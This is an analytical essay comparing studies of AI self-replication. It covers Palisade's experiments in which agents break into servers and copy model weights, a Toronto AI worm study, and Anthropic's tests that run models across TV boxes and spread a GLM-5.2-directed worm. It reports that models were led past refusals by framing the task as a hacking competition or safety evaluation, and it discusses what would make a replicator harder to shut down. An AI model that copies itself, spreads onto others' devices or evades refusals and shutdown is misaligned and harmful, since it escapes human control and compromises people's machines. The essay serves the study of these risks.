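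The British and Chinese results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Fudan team gave models access to a machine and asked them to copy themselves, while the British institute tested, among other skills, whether models could obtain machines and weights. The institute scored each skill separately, so it did not find out whether any model could combine them.

RepliBench's reassuring results do not apply very well to household devices, because a worm that takes over other people's machines never has to pass identity checks. Keeping a copy running would still be difficult, perhaps more so on a TV box, which its owner may switch off every night.

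### Palisade adds the break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the first study it knew of in which a model broke into a machine and copied itself there in full. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a website with a deliberate security flaw on another. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to take control of the second machine, copy over a model and its harness, and get the model running. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests.

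The study became known for showing that success had risen in a year from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The researchers had both models copy the weights of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The figures therefore measure how well Claude could install another company's model on a machine it had broken into, not how well it could copy itself.

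Palisade recorded how far each run got. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
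| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

Opus 4 took control of the target every time, so the improvement from 6 to 81 percent came entirely from the later steps. In most runs, Opus 4 failed to move the weights to the target. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the software, but the copied model rarely responded. Installing the copy was much harder for these models than breaking in, at least when the break-in was as easy as Palisade had made it.

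Surprisingly, Qwen3.6-27B did better than a 122-billion-parameter model, which is more than four times its size. It succeeded in 33 percent of its runs, as did GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The difference between the two open-weight models may be due as much to their harnesses as to the models themselves. Both had to hand the copying over to a second agent once they had broken in. Qwen3.6-27B did this in 27 of 28 cases, while the larger model, which used a different harness, did so in only 15 of 30. Air and colleagues had not tuned either harness for the task, and they think a better one could raise the success rates.

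Refusals would be a weak safeguard. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59 runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. But the researchers could often get around a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

### The chain across four countries

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy, but in most of these runs Palisade's own software saved the newly infected machine and started the next round. Gregory Kurtzer later objected to this kind of help in Anthropic's experiments. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent for the second copy and 6 percent for the third.

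The researchers then tried it without that help. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second, copied its weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy, which did the same to the third. The copy on the third machine infected the fourth. Each target had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

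A model within Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter limit had thus completed most of the copying cycle five months before the warning. But this was a single demonstration, so it does not show how often such a chain would succeed. If each step worked 33 percent of the time and the model had only one try at each, about one chain in 27 would get that far.

The model did not have to look for targets either. Its instructions named the machine to attack, and the researchers had set up that name to point to the next machine in the chain each time. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding powerful servers that are reachable and poorly protected. Their targets had no defenses beyond the flawed website, and the login details for each machine were stored in a way that the researchers say real sites rarely use.

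Outside experts mostly focused on how weak the targets were. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, as saying that such test environments are often "like soft jelly". He still thought the research valuable, but expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI going rogue on its own.

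O'Reilly's objection limits what the study can show about breaking in, but it applies less to the copying results. The machines were ordinary rented servers, and a model that can install itself on one can probably install itself on a similar server it reached another way.

### The worm of June 2026

A month later, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), the study that Zhou and Freeman cite as prior work on AI worms. They tested whether a worm could work out a separate attack for each machine it met. To do this, they built an isolated imitation of a company network, with 33 virtual machines standing in for servers, workstations and IoT devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran security software.

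The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for a week each time. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62 percent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Because the worm occasionally rewrote its own code, the researchers checked what it had done by inspecting the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

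Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the model chose a suitable attack but made errors in the code. Different copies of the worm made up for this by trying the same machine again.

But retries helped only up to a point. After a week, the worm still did not control about ten machines. If every attempt had had an independent 44 percent chance of success, it would have taken over nearly the whole network after a few tries at each machine. Some machines were evidently much harder for it than others, and retrying helps less when the model keeps failing for the same reason.

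The worm also exploited some flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with such flaws and gave the worm access to published information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The worm relied heavily on the human-written harness, which divided each attack into phases, checked that each phase was finished before the next began, kept track of any passwords the worm found and supplied reference material when the model needed it. At first, the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the worm on new machines, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it controlled.

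Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests had underestimated models that can run on a single GPU, because those models lacked information more than decision-making ability. Part of the worm's skill may also have come from the people who wrote it, as with ordinary worms. That matters for judging the model but would matter little to a victim, since the harness spreads along with the worm.

The study is less relevant to household devices than it might seem, because the infected IoT devices did not run the model themselves. They sent requests to machines with GPUs, and the model needed a GPU with up to 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers do not name the model or give its size, but a GPU like that can hold models well above Anthropic's limit for a small one.

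In the worm's 15 main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model throughout, so the worm spread its program without having to install a model anywhere. The researchers tested installing a model separately, on machines with their own GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Zhou and Freeman's short description of this work, in which agents break into a machine and copy a model's weights to it, also makes the two tests sound like one.

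### Why a small model succeeded for Palisade

Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that small models still made mistakes when combining the steps of replication, but Qwen3.6-27B had already combined them in May.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a model that fails two times out of three certainly makes mistakes. But Anthropic's forecast treats end-to-end replication as something that small models have yet to reach, and by Palisade's standard one of them had reached it. The tests differed in several ways that could explain this:

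| | Palisade's four-country chain | Anthropic's copying test |
|---|---|---|
| Target machines | Servers with data-center GPUs | Cloud computers imitating Android devices |
| Getting in | The model had to find and use a planted flaw | No login needed |
| Where the model ran | On each machine that it took over | On a separate server |
| What it installed | Its own weights and harness | Llama 3.1 8B |
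| Result | Three copies in a row, by a 27-billion-parameter model | All eight machines in four of five trials, by GLM-5.2 |

Anthropic made the break-in easier than Palisade did, so if small models struggled in Anthropic's tests, the break-in cannot be the reason.

Anthropic may have tested weaker small models. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's summary of the post, lists five models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 26B, Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3.6-27B is not among them. Qwen3.5-9B has a third as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B and belongs to an earlier generation. The generation seems to matter a great deal. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B took control of the target in 36 percent of its runs, and its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 81 percent.

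The hardware probably matters as well. Each server in Palisade's chain had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, more than Anthropic's 15 TV boxes have combined. Standard software for running language models is made for such servers. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B failed to start the new copy in 11 of the 27 runs in which it had transferred the weights. An Android device has a different kind of processor and lacks most of that software, so a model has more chances to fail there.

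Speed is another obstacle to repeating Palisade's result on TV boxes. Qwen3.6-27B, which completed the chain, would run much more slowly on cheap hardware than Gemma 4 26B, which Anthropic ran on the boxes. The two models are almost the same size by Anthropic's definition, but Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. Qwen uses all 27 billion, so it needs roughly seven times as much computation to produce the same amount of text.

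The tests also had different standards for success. Palisade counted a run as successful after one working copy, and its longest chain had three. The best result in Anthropic's test was reaching eight machines. A model that usually manages one or two copies could therefore look capable in Palisade's test and unreliable in Anthropic's.

An older result suggests that hardware and the choice of model matter more than any general inability of small models to carry out a long task. Air and colleagues note that in the Fudan study, a 2024 Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters, just over Anthropic's limit, copied itself in 70 percent of trials. It ran on an ordinary computer and did not have to break into a system. If hardware and model choice do matter more, Zhou and Freeman's forecast is too cautious about small models on powerful servers, where one had already replicated, and the open question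 is how soon one could replicate on household devices.

The most direct way to find out would be to run Anthropic's copying test on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same kind of separate server that GLM-5.2 used. If it reached most of the eight machines, small models would already have the ability that Zhou and Freeman expect them to gain by the end of the year. If it failed, Palisade's chain probably depended heavily on its powerful servers and on having each target named in advance. Palisade has published its code, so other researchers could also run its test on Qwen3.5-9B to see whether that model does better there.

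## Whether small models can run and install themselves on household devices

Every machine in Palisade's four-country chain had a data-center GPU. The TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman bought had 4 gigabytes of memory each and ran a version of Android that, according to QbitAI, the manufacturer almost never updates. A replicator could operate on hardware like this only if a capable enough model could run there and the replicator could get it running without help. Zhou and Freeman tested these abilities separately, with different models on different machines.

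### Fitting the model onto the boxes

The model on the TV boxes was Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B. InfoQ's *Google Released Gemma 4 with a Focus on Local-First, On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists its requirements as 17 gigabytes of storage and 24 gigabytes of memory. A single TV box has far too little of either. Most of the storage is for the weights. The memory figure is higher because a computer also needs room for its other software and for the text the model is processing.

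The Chinese technology outlet Chaping (差评) reports in *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) that the researchers quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits, before dividing it among 15 TV boxes. This reduced it to 17 gigabytes, or a little over 1.1 per box. At 16 bits per parameter, the precision at which developers usually publish weights, the model would take up 52 gigabytes, or about 3.5 per box, which would leave almost no memory for Android.

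The "A4B" in the name refers to the roughly 4 billion parameters the model uses for each token, or 3.8 billion according to the technology site The Decoder. Many of the parameters are in 128 groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of these groups for each token. The other 22 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. A model built this way needs a lot of memory relative to the computation it does. That suited the TV boxes, which together have a fair amount of memory but very little computing power.

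A model can be split across machines because it processes each token in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of a few thousand numbers, uses its own weights to calculate a new list, and passes that to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the next token. If one box holds the first two layers and another holds the next two, the weights stay in place and the first box sends only its list, a few kilobytes, over the network. QbitAI reports that each of the 15 boxes handled two layers and that all the boxes were on one local network.

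The researchers did the splitting by hand, so Gemma did nothing to get itself onto the boxes.

### What the splitting costs

Splitting a model across boxes gives it more memory but does not make it faster. Each box must wait for the previous one to finish with a token, and the first box cannot start on the next token until the fifteenth has finished the current one, because each new token depends on those before it. Chaping points out that the boxes therefore spend most of their time waiting. At 0.39 tokens per second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, so each box worked for about 0.17 seconds and was idle for the other 2.4.

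*Gemma 4 26B Runs at 7 Tokens/Sec on a $150 CPU-Only Desktop* describes a test of the same model on a used office-type computer with a 2018 processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics chip. The desktop was about 18 times as fast as the TV boxes, which cost $825 in total. It ran each token through the whole model in 0.14 seconds, less than the average time a TV box took to process its two layers and send on the result. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have compressed the model differently, but an old desktop with enough memory is clearly a much better host than a group of TV boxes.

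A 500-word page is about 670 tokens, so the boxes would need almost half an hour to write one. Agents write much more than that. An agent that produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands during a job would need about 36 hours on the boxes or two hours on the desktop. It would also have to read error messages and other output. Reading is usually faster than writing, because a model can process many tokens of existing text together, but it would still be slow on hardware this weak.

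The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) argues in *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) that slowness alone would not stop a program that runs in the background for a long time. That is true, but a job that takes a day and a half has much more time to go wrong than one that takes two hours.

The most likely failure is that a box goes offline. If each box were switched on and connected 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent each, the figure would be 86 percent. A group that lost one box would be missing two of its 30 layers and could not produce another token until it got them back. QbitAI writes that unplugging any one box would not affect the network as a whole, which may be true of a botnet with millions of devices but not of a single group. Software for running a split model can pass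 the missing box's work to a spare that holds the same layers, but each copy of the model would then need more than 15 boxes.

Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so most groups would have to span several homes. Chaping expects this to make everything worse, since the boxes would have to connect through broadband, routers and firewalls, and a neighbor downloading a film could delay the whole chain.

The boxes are so slow that ordinary network delays may make only a modest difference. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra twentieth of a second, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6. Connecting the boxes would probably be harder, because home routers usually block connections from outside. The experiment avoided this problem by using one local network.

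### Smaller models and better devices

Some models fit on a single TV box. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* says that E2B, the smallest version of Gemma 4, can run in less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory on some devices. The next version up, E4B, takes about 2.5 gigabytes after quantization, according to The Decoder. Saxton ran his 1-billion-parameter model on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's boxes.

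A replicator whose model fits on one device would not have to keep a group of devices together, but its model would be much weaker. Chaping reports that even the much larger Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-9B failed Anthropic's copying test. A replicator could therefore run a small model on one device and be very unlikely to copy itself, or spread a larger model across many devices and have a somewhat better chance.

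Better household devices would ease this problem. *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* (Downing, November 2026) describes Garlic LLM, a program that runs Qwen3.5-9B on a PlayStation 4, a games console from 2013. The console produces 31 to 39 tokens per second without an internet connection, 80 to 100 times as fast as the TV boxes. It does so even though Qwen3.5-9B uses all 9 billion of its parameters for every token and so needs more than twice as much computation as Gemma.

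However, people wrote this program specifically for the console, and it bypasses the software that normally controls the graphics chip. It also works only on a "jailbroken" PlayStation, one whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. The program shows how much speed a skilled programmer can get out of old household hardware, but a replicator would first have to get into the console and then do this work without a human programmer.

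TV boxes are thus among the slowest household devices that can run a capable model at all. Zhou and Freeman probably chose well if they wanted to show that expensive chips are not strictly necessary. But we can't infer much from their result about ovens, cameras and other devices that have less memory than a TV box. Fifteen devices with half a gigabyte of memory each could not together hold Gemma 4 26B, even if they ran nothing else.

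### From 15 boxes to 2 million

Zhou and Freeman also estimated what boxes could do in a network the size of the Kimwolf botnet, which had about 2 million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, that many boxes would run about 133,000 copies of the model. ifanr and QbitAI both report the researchers' estimate that the boxes together would have as much computing power as about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in AI data centers.

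QbitAI adds that the copies would produce 80,000 tokens per second in total. This does not match the speed measured on the boxes:

| Speed of each group | Total for 133,000 groups |
|---|---|
| 0.39 tokens per second, as measured | About 52,000 tokens per second |
| 0.6 tokens per second | About 80,000 tokens per second |

The higher total, 80,000 tokens per second, requires each group to be about one and a half times as fast as the one the researchers built. QbitAI does not explain the difference. A group could exceed 0.39 tokens per second in total if it worked on several texts at once, since most of its boxes would otherwise be idle, but QbitAI does not say whether the estimate assumes this. If 80,000 tokens per second is the output of 40 H100s, then 52,000 is the output of about 26.

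The number of copies is uncertain too. Kimwolf's 2 million devices included many cheap routers, which usually have much less memory than a TV box. Reaching the estimated number would also require every device to be switched on, with no spares. But a group may need fewer than 15 boxes. If each box could set aside 2 gigabytes for the weights, nine could hold them, and 2 million boxes could run about 220,000 copies.

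Chaping objects to the comparison itself. Forty H100s in one building have very fast connections and can all work on a single large model, which 2 million TV boxes scattered across the internet could not do. Each copy on the boxes would still take half an hour to write a page, no matter how many others there were. Their combined computing power would be useful only for work that divides into many small, separate jobs.

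Self-copying may be work of that kind, since each copy would look for its own targets. But 26 or 40 H100s is little computing power compared with a large AI data center, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at least as fast. The researchers' main concern is the lack of an off switch, and the exact amount of computing power matters little to that concern.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

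In the set-up test, Qwen3.5-9B had to install Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of hardware and get it to produce text. The hardware ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board popular with hobbyists and robot builders, to Macs and a machine with an RTX 4090, an expensive gaming graphics card. Chaping reports that the hardware included Nvidia and AMD chips, and Windows and Mac computers.

ifanr calls this the most underestimated stage of replication and the one that demands most of the model. The model has to find versions of several programs that work with the processor and with each other, and one wrong choice can leave the installed model unable to start. Palisade's results support ifanr's view, because Claude Opus 4 broke into every target but rarely produced a working copy.

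Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware. This is impressive for such a small model, given that no agent in METR's 2023 tests managed a comparable installation on one rented server. But eight of nine is the share of hardware types, not of attempts, so it isn't the model's success rate. In a related test, the model succeeded at the set-up task only 45 percent of the time when it had no notes from earlier attempts. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in four tries about 91 percent of the time. Eight of nine is therefore roughly what one would expect if the model usually fails on the first try but gets several tries on each machine.

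A replicator might also get several tries, so the lower reliability would not necessarily stop it. Retrying would take time, but a replicator on a TV box would have plenty. However, each failed attempt could leave a half-finished installation that interferes with the next.

QbitAI, ifanr and Chaping do not name the type of hardware the model failed on. Household devices are mostly weak, so failure on the weakest machine would count against the warning more than failure on a powerful one with unusual software. The machines that these outlets do name are mostly ordinary computers, and many people have already published instructions and software for running models on them. Nvidia's Jetson Nano is the closest to a household device, but unlike a $55 TV box, it was made for people who want to run AI programs.

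The task may also have been easier because Qwen3.5-9B had to install an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than a copy of itself. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, and most software for running language models has long supported it. The two models are similar in size, so memory would not make much difference, but a newer model often needs newer versions of the software, which an unusual device may not support.

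### What the notes and the outside help added

Small models tend to get stuck. Chaping explains that some would repeat one approach endlessly, so the researchers began replacing the model with a fresh instance from time to time. In this system, which they called Memento, before each replacement the old instance wrote down what it had tried and what had gone wrong.

The researchers ran it for six generations on the set-up task. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time and later ones between 61 and 84 percent, though most English-language coverage gave only the best figure. They compared the process to Lamarckian evolution, the discredited theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison fits in one respect, because later instances benefited from what earlier ones had left.

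It is harder to tell whether the later generations had learned anything. According to ifanr, each new instance inherited its predecessor's code and working environment as well as the notes. An instance that starts with most of the software installed may succeed because it has less left to do. Inherited software would help a replicator finish an installation on one difficult device but would not help much on the next, where nothing is installed yet. Notes such as "this version does not work on this processor" would help on both devices if they had the same processor.

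The fresh start may also help. A model whose working memory is full of failed attempts at one idea is likely to try that idea again, while a new instance with a short note is not. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to compare instances that got only the notes, only the half-finished installation, or neither.

The strength of the result also depends on the number of runs, which the press accounts leave out. If each generation had 20 runs, for instance, 45 percent would be nine successes and 61 percent about 12, a difference that could easily be luck. An increase to 84 percent, or about 17 successes, would be much harder to explain as luck.

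In another test, the researchers let Qwen3.5-9B ask a much stronger model for help when it got stuck. QbitAI identifies the stronger model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and reports that the help was useless because Qwen often did not know what to ask. This suggests that Qwen's main problem was working out what had gone wrong.

The small models gained little from asking Claude for help, which suggests that companies would not weaken a replicator much by closing its accounts. But the small model had to decide when to ask and what to say. A stronger model that could see the errors for itself and direct the work might do much better, as GLM-5.2 did in the copying test, although the replicator would then need somewhere to run that model.

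### How long a TV box would take

A TV box is much slower than most of the machines in the set-up test. The researchers therefore estimated the installation time from the inference speed on the real boxes and the amount of computation the set-up task required. ifanr reports that Qwen3.5-9B would take about 28 to 51 hours to complete one installation.

This is an estimate, and nobody timed a TV box doing the job. It is plausible, because at 0.39 tokens per second a model would write between 39,000 and 72,000 tokens in that time, which is reasonable for a long job with many errors to correct. The calculation may have used a different speed, since 0.39 is the figure for Gemma, and Qwen3.5-9B needs more computation per token. Qwen3.5-9B also needs more than one box, because its weights take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

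On a faster device such as the PlayStation 4, the same amount of writing would take roughly 20 to 35 minutes at the speed Downing reports. The time spent waiting for downloads would not shrink in the same way, so the whole job would take longer than that, but probably not days.

The estimate covers only the set-up step, not the time needed to find a device, get into it and send it several gigabytes of weights. Failed attempts might also add to the time. If each attempt takes 28 to 51 hours, whether or not it works, a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would need 62 to 113 hours on average for each success. At the best rate with notes, 84 percent, it would need 33 to 61 hours. These figures are consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a replicator's numbers would take days to double.

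A job of this length also requires the devices to stay on. A TV box that its owner switches off at night would interrupt a 28-hour installation at least once. Notes might help, since a new instance could read what the old one had done and continue. But the researchers used notes to help models that were stuck, and a sudden loss of power is different because the old instance has no warning to write anything down.

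### Different models did different parts

Three different models took part in these experiments, and each did only some of what a replicator would need to do:

| Model | What it did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Ran on 15 real TV boxes | Install itself on them |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Installed another model on eight of nine types of hardware | Install a copy of itself |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ran where Qwen had installed it | Install anything |

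The hardware result is fairly reliable. The set-up result is less precise, but it is still good evidence that a 9-billion-parameter model can solve the kinds of installation problems that would stop a fixed script.

Even together, they leave out a task that a replicator on TV boxes would have to do for each copy. The set-up test required a working model on one machine at a time. A replicator based on Gemma 4 26B would have to divide the model among about 15 machines, get each part running, and connect the parts in the right order. The researchers did all of this by hand, so the experiment does not show whether a small model could do it.

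The estimate of 28 to 51 hours for a full installation also isn't enough to work out how long a group of 15 boxes would take, because that depends on how similar the boxes are. If they were identical, a model could work out the installation once, and repeating it on the other 14 might take little longer than copying the files. If every box were different and each took as long as a full installation, all 15 would take between 18 and 32 days, and the first boxes would have to stay infected and switched on until the last was ready.

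## Whether the full copying cycle was demonstrated

To show that the parts of the copying cycle work together, Zhou and Freeman needed a program that could find other machines, install a model on them and repeat the process from there. They ran two tests, but did some of the work themselves in both.

### Eight machines, five trials

The main test used eight machines in Google's cloud, running software that imitated Android 15. The researchers sealed off the network with a firewall and planted a worm on one machine. Nolan reports that the worm's task was to find the other machines, copy itself onto them and set up a working AI model on each.

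GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the full copying cycle. QbitAI reports that it reached all eight machines in four of the five trials and seven in the other. If the eight include the starting machine, GLM-5.2 made 34 of 35 possible new infections.

Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate. A worm with a 50 percent chance of taking over the whole network in each trial would succeed in at least four of five trials about 19 percent of the time. In the fifth trial, though, the worm nearly took over the whole network, which suggests that GLM-5.2's true success rate is fairly high.

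Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the cycle. The stronger models must have been closed, since no other open-weight model completed it. Nolan, Wright and QbitAI give scores only for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's result is more important here because a worm cannot carry a model's weights if the developer has never released them.

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-9B failed. Accounts differ on how badly the smaller models did. Nolan writes that they could handle individual steps but "couldn't string them together", while QbitAI says they frequently broke down over long sequences. In their own summary, Zhou and Freeman say only that small models make mistakes when they combine the steps.

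Neither Nolan nor QbitAI reports which step each model failed at, or whether any of the smaller models infected a few machines before stopping. A worm that reaches three of eight machines fails this test even though it has spread. The small models may also have failed by chance if there were few trials. With five trials each, a model that could take over the whole network a third of the time would fail all five about 13 percent of the time.

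### Why long sequences fail

Suppose infecting one new machine takes ten steps, such as checking how much memory it has or confirming that the weights arrived undamaged, and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It will get all ten right about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it had to infect seven machines without a failure, it would succeed about once in 1,600 attempts.

GLM-5.2 did far better than that. To infect all seven other machines in 80 percent of trials, a model needs to succeed on each machine about 97 percent of the time. If infecting a machine takes ten equally difficult steps, the model needs to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time.

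GLM-5.2 probably made more mistakes than this but noticed them and tried again. If a model gets a second try at each step, and the second try is as likely to work as the first, a 90 percent success rate per step becomes 99 percent. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 35 to 90 percent.

Small models seem to be worse at recovering from a failed attempt. In the set-up test, some of them repeated one approach endlessly, and a second try doesn't help a model that does the same thing again.

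The example assumes that every step is equally hard, which is rarely true. A model that gets nine steps right every time and the tenth 35 percent of the time also has a 35 percent chance of finishing. Its developers could fix it by improving one skill, whereas a model that is slightly unreliable at everything needs to improve at every step, so it would help to know where each small model failed.

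In Palisade's tests, most of Claude's failures came in the steps after the break-in. Later Claude models quickly got better at those steps, and an expert quoted by Live Science called that trajectory "genuinely new".

The UK's AI Security Institute did not claim that a model that passed every component task in RepliBench could replicate from end to end. One task, Recursive Replication, did include a short chain of copying. An agent had to put copies of itself on a network of machines, and the institute checked whether a copy could then do the same. The best models of the time struggled with this kind of task.

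### Two networks and a connecting machine

The worm's spread to all eight machines does not prove that its copies made further copies. If every machine in the network could reach every other, the original worm could have infected the other seven by itself. QbitAI reports that new generations of the worm did start up, but the final count would be the same if they had infected no machines.

The researchers' second test made this harder. According to their description, which ifanr reproduces, the test had two networks of eight machines and a 17th machine connecting them. Within each network, every machine could reach every other. The worm started on one machine and could find the other network only by reaching the connecting machine and searching again from there. A worm that searched only from its starting point could have infected at most nine machines.

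Crossing between the test's two networks is a little more like spreading between homes than within one. A hijacked TV box can often reach other devices in the same home, but it needs a way past the router to reach the neighbors' devices. The test provided a machine that belonged to both networks, which two neighboring homes may not have.

The researchers offset the added difficulty by handling the break-ins and model set-up themselves. Wright and ifanr describe the design but do not report how often any model succeeded.

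Neither test required a model to do everything:

| Stage | Eight-machine test | Two-network test |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | The model did this | The model had to do this, and to search again from the connecting machine |
| Gain control | The machines required no login | The researchers handled this |
| Get a model running | The model did this | The researchers handled this |
| Continue from there | The researchers' software launched each new program, which the model then directed | The model had to continue through the connecting machine |

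If a model had passed both tests, it would have shown every skill except breaking in, but not the ability to use them all in one run. The ten-step example shows how much performance can drop when a model has to combine them.

### What "upper bound" means here

Zhou and Freeman describe the eight-machine result as "an upper bound on real-world success" because they had made it trivial to gain control. The chance of infecting a device is the chance of getting into it multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps succeed. The test fixed the chance of getting in at 100 percent. If GLM-5.2 can complete the remaining steps on 97 percent of the devices it enters but can enter only one in ten, it will infect just under 10 percent of the devices it tries.

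The rest of the job would probably be harder on real devices too. All eight machines ran the same imitation of Android, so a method that worked on one should have worked on the others. Android 15 is a fairly recent version, whereas manufacturers of cheap TV boxes often leave them on old software. Unlike cloud machines, real devices may also be switched off at night.

The bound applies only to GLM-5.2 with this harness, and someone could build a better harness or use a better model. It also limits only the success rate per device, so an outbreak could still be large if a worm reached many devices. The test had only seven other machines for GLM-5.2 to infect. A worm that succeeded on just under 10 percent of the devices it tried would infect about 97 if it tried a thousand.

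### GLM-5.2 installed a different model

In the eight-machine test, GLM-5.2 directed the worm from a separate server. According to QbitAI, the worm transferred the harness and the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to each new machine. The worm then had to get Llama running, and its next generation started only after a check that the installation worked.

This is not a model copying itself. If someone switched off the server, the infected machines would each still have a working copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but nothing capable of directing the worm. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the small models that failed this test in 2026, so it almost certainly couldn't take over.

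The result still shows that a language model can repeatedly move several gigabytes of weights to a new machine and get them running there without a person correcting its mistakes. Most of the skills involved are the same whichever model's weights are copied. With much larger weights, the model might also have to find a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory or divide the weights among several machines.

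The researchers could find out how much the substitution mattered by giving GLM-5.2 the same task on a network of servers large enough to hold it, and having it install its own weights. The model would then actually be copying itself, though not on household devices. A 27-billion-parameter model had already done this in Palisade's four-country chain.

The arrangement in Anthropic's test could also be useful to a criminal. Slava Gomenyuk reports on the Russian science site N + 1 that a more effective worm would use a large model to work out the strategy and small models to carry out parts of it (Гоменюк, 2026). The article is titled *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства* ("Anthropic's self-replicating AI worm infected and used smart devices").

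A criminal could run GLM-5.2 on a rented server and use small models on the hijacked devices for simpler jobs. But the police could stop the worm by finding and seizing the server, at least until its operator set up another. The eight-machine test therefore demonstrated something closer to an ordinary botnet controlled by a language model than to the replicator Zhou and Freeman warn about, which can't be switched off.

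Gomenyuk's article mixes up separate experiments. It says that GLM-5.2 replicated across the 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second, but the model on the boxes was Gemma 4 26B, and the researchers had put it there by hand. If GLM-5.2 had copied itself across those boxes, Anthropic would have had the demonstration its critics said was missing. The article's subheading also says that the worm infected devices "regardless of their type", but the test in which a worm spread had only one type of device. The varied hardware was used in the set-up test, which involved no spreading.

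### The critics' objections and the design

Gregory Kurtzer is right that the machines needed no login, so the test did not measure how often GLM-5.2 would get into a real device. Saxton thinks computing power is no longer the hard part and that the important question is what a model is allowed to do. He compared the missing login to the missing check in his own test, which involved a nonexistent garage light.

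QbitAI was less concerned about the shortcut, arguing that tests of hacking ability such as CyberGym and ExploitBench had repeatedly shown that AI can find targets and exploit flaws in them. That is a reasonable argument for studying the later stages separately. But a good score on a hacking test does not show how often a model would get into a locked TV box, or whether it would then complete the rest of the cycle.

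The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which almost always got into Palisade's targets. Palisade had planted the flaws in those targets, so this suggests only that GLM-5.2 could break into badly protected machines, but many household devices are badly protected. GLM-5.2's safeguards probably wouldn't have prevented this, since CAISI found that they allow it to help develop attacks on software.

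Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs. How much this matters depends on where that software ran. If the worm carried it to each machine as part of its harness, it was part of the worm, just as the script was part of Mirai. If it ran outside the infected machines, the worm depended on help it would not have outside the experiment.

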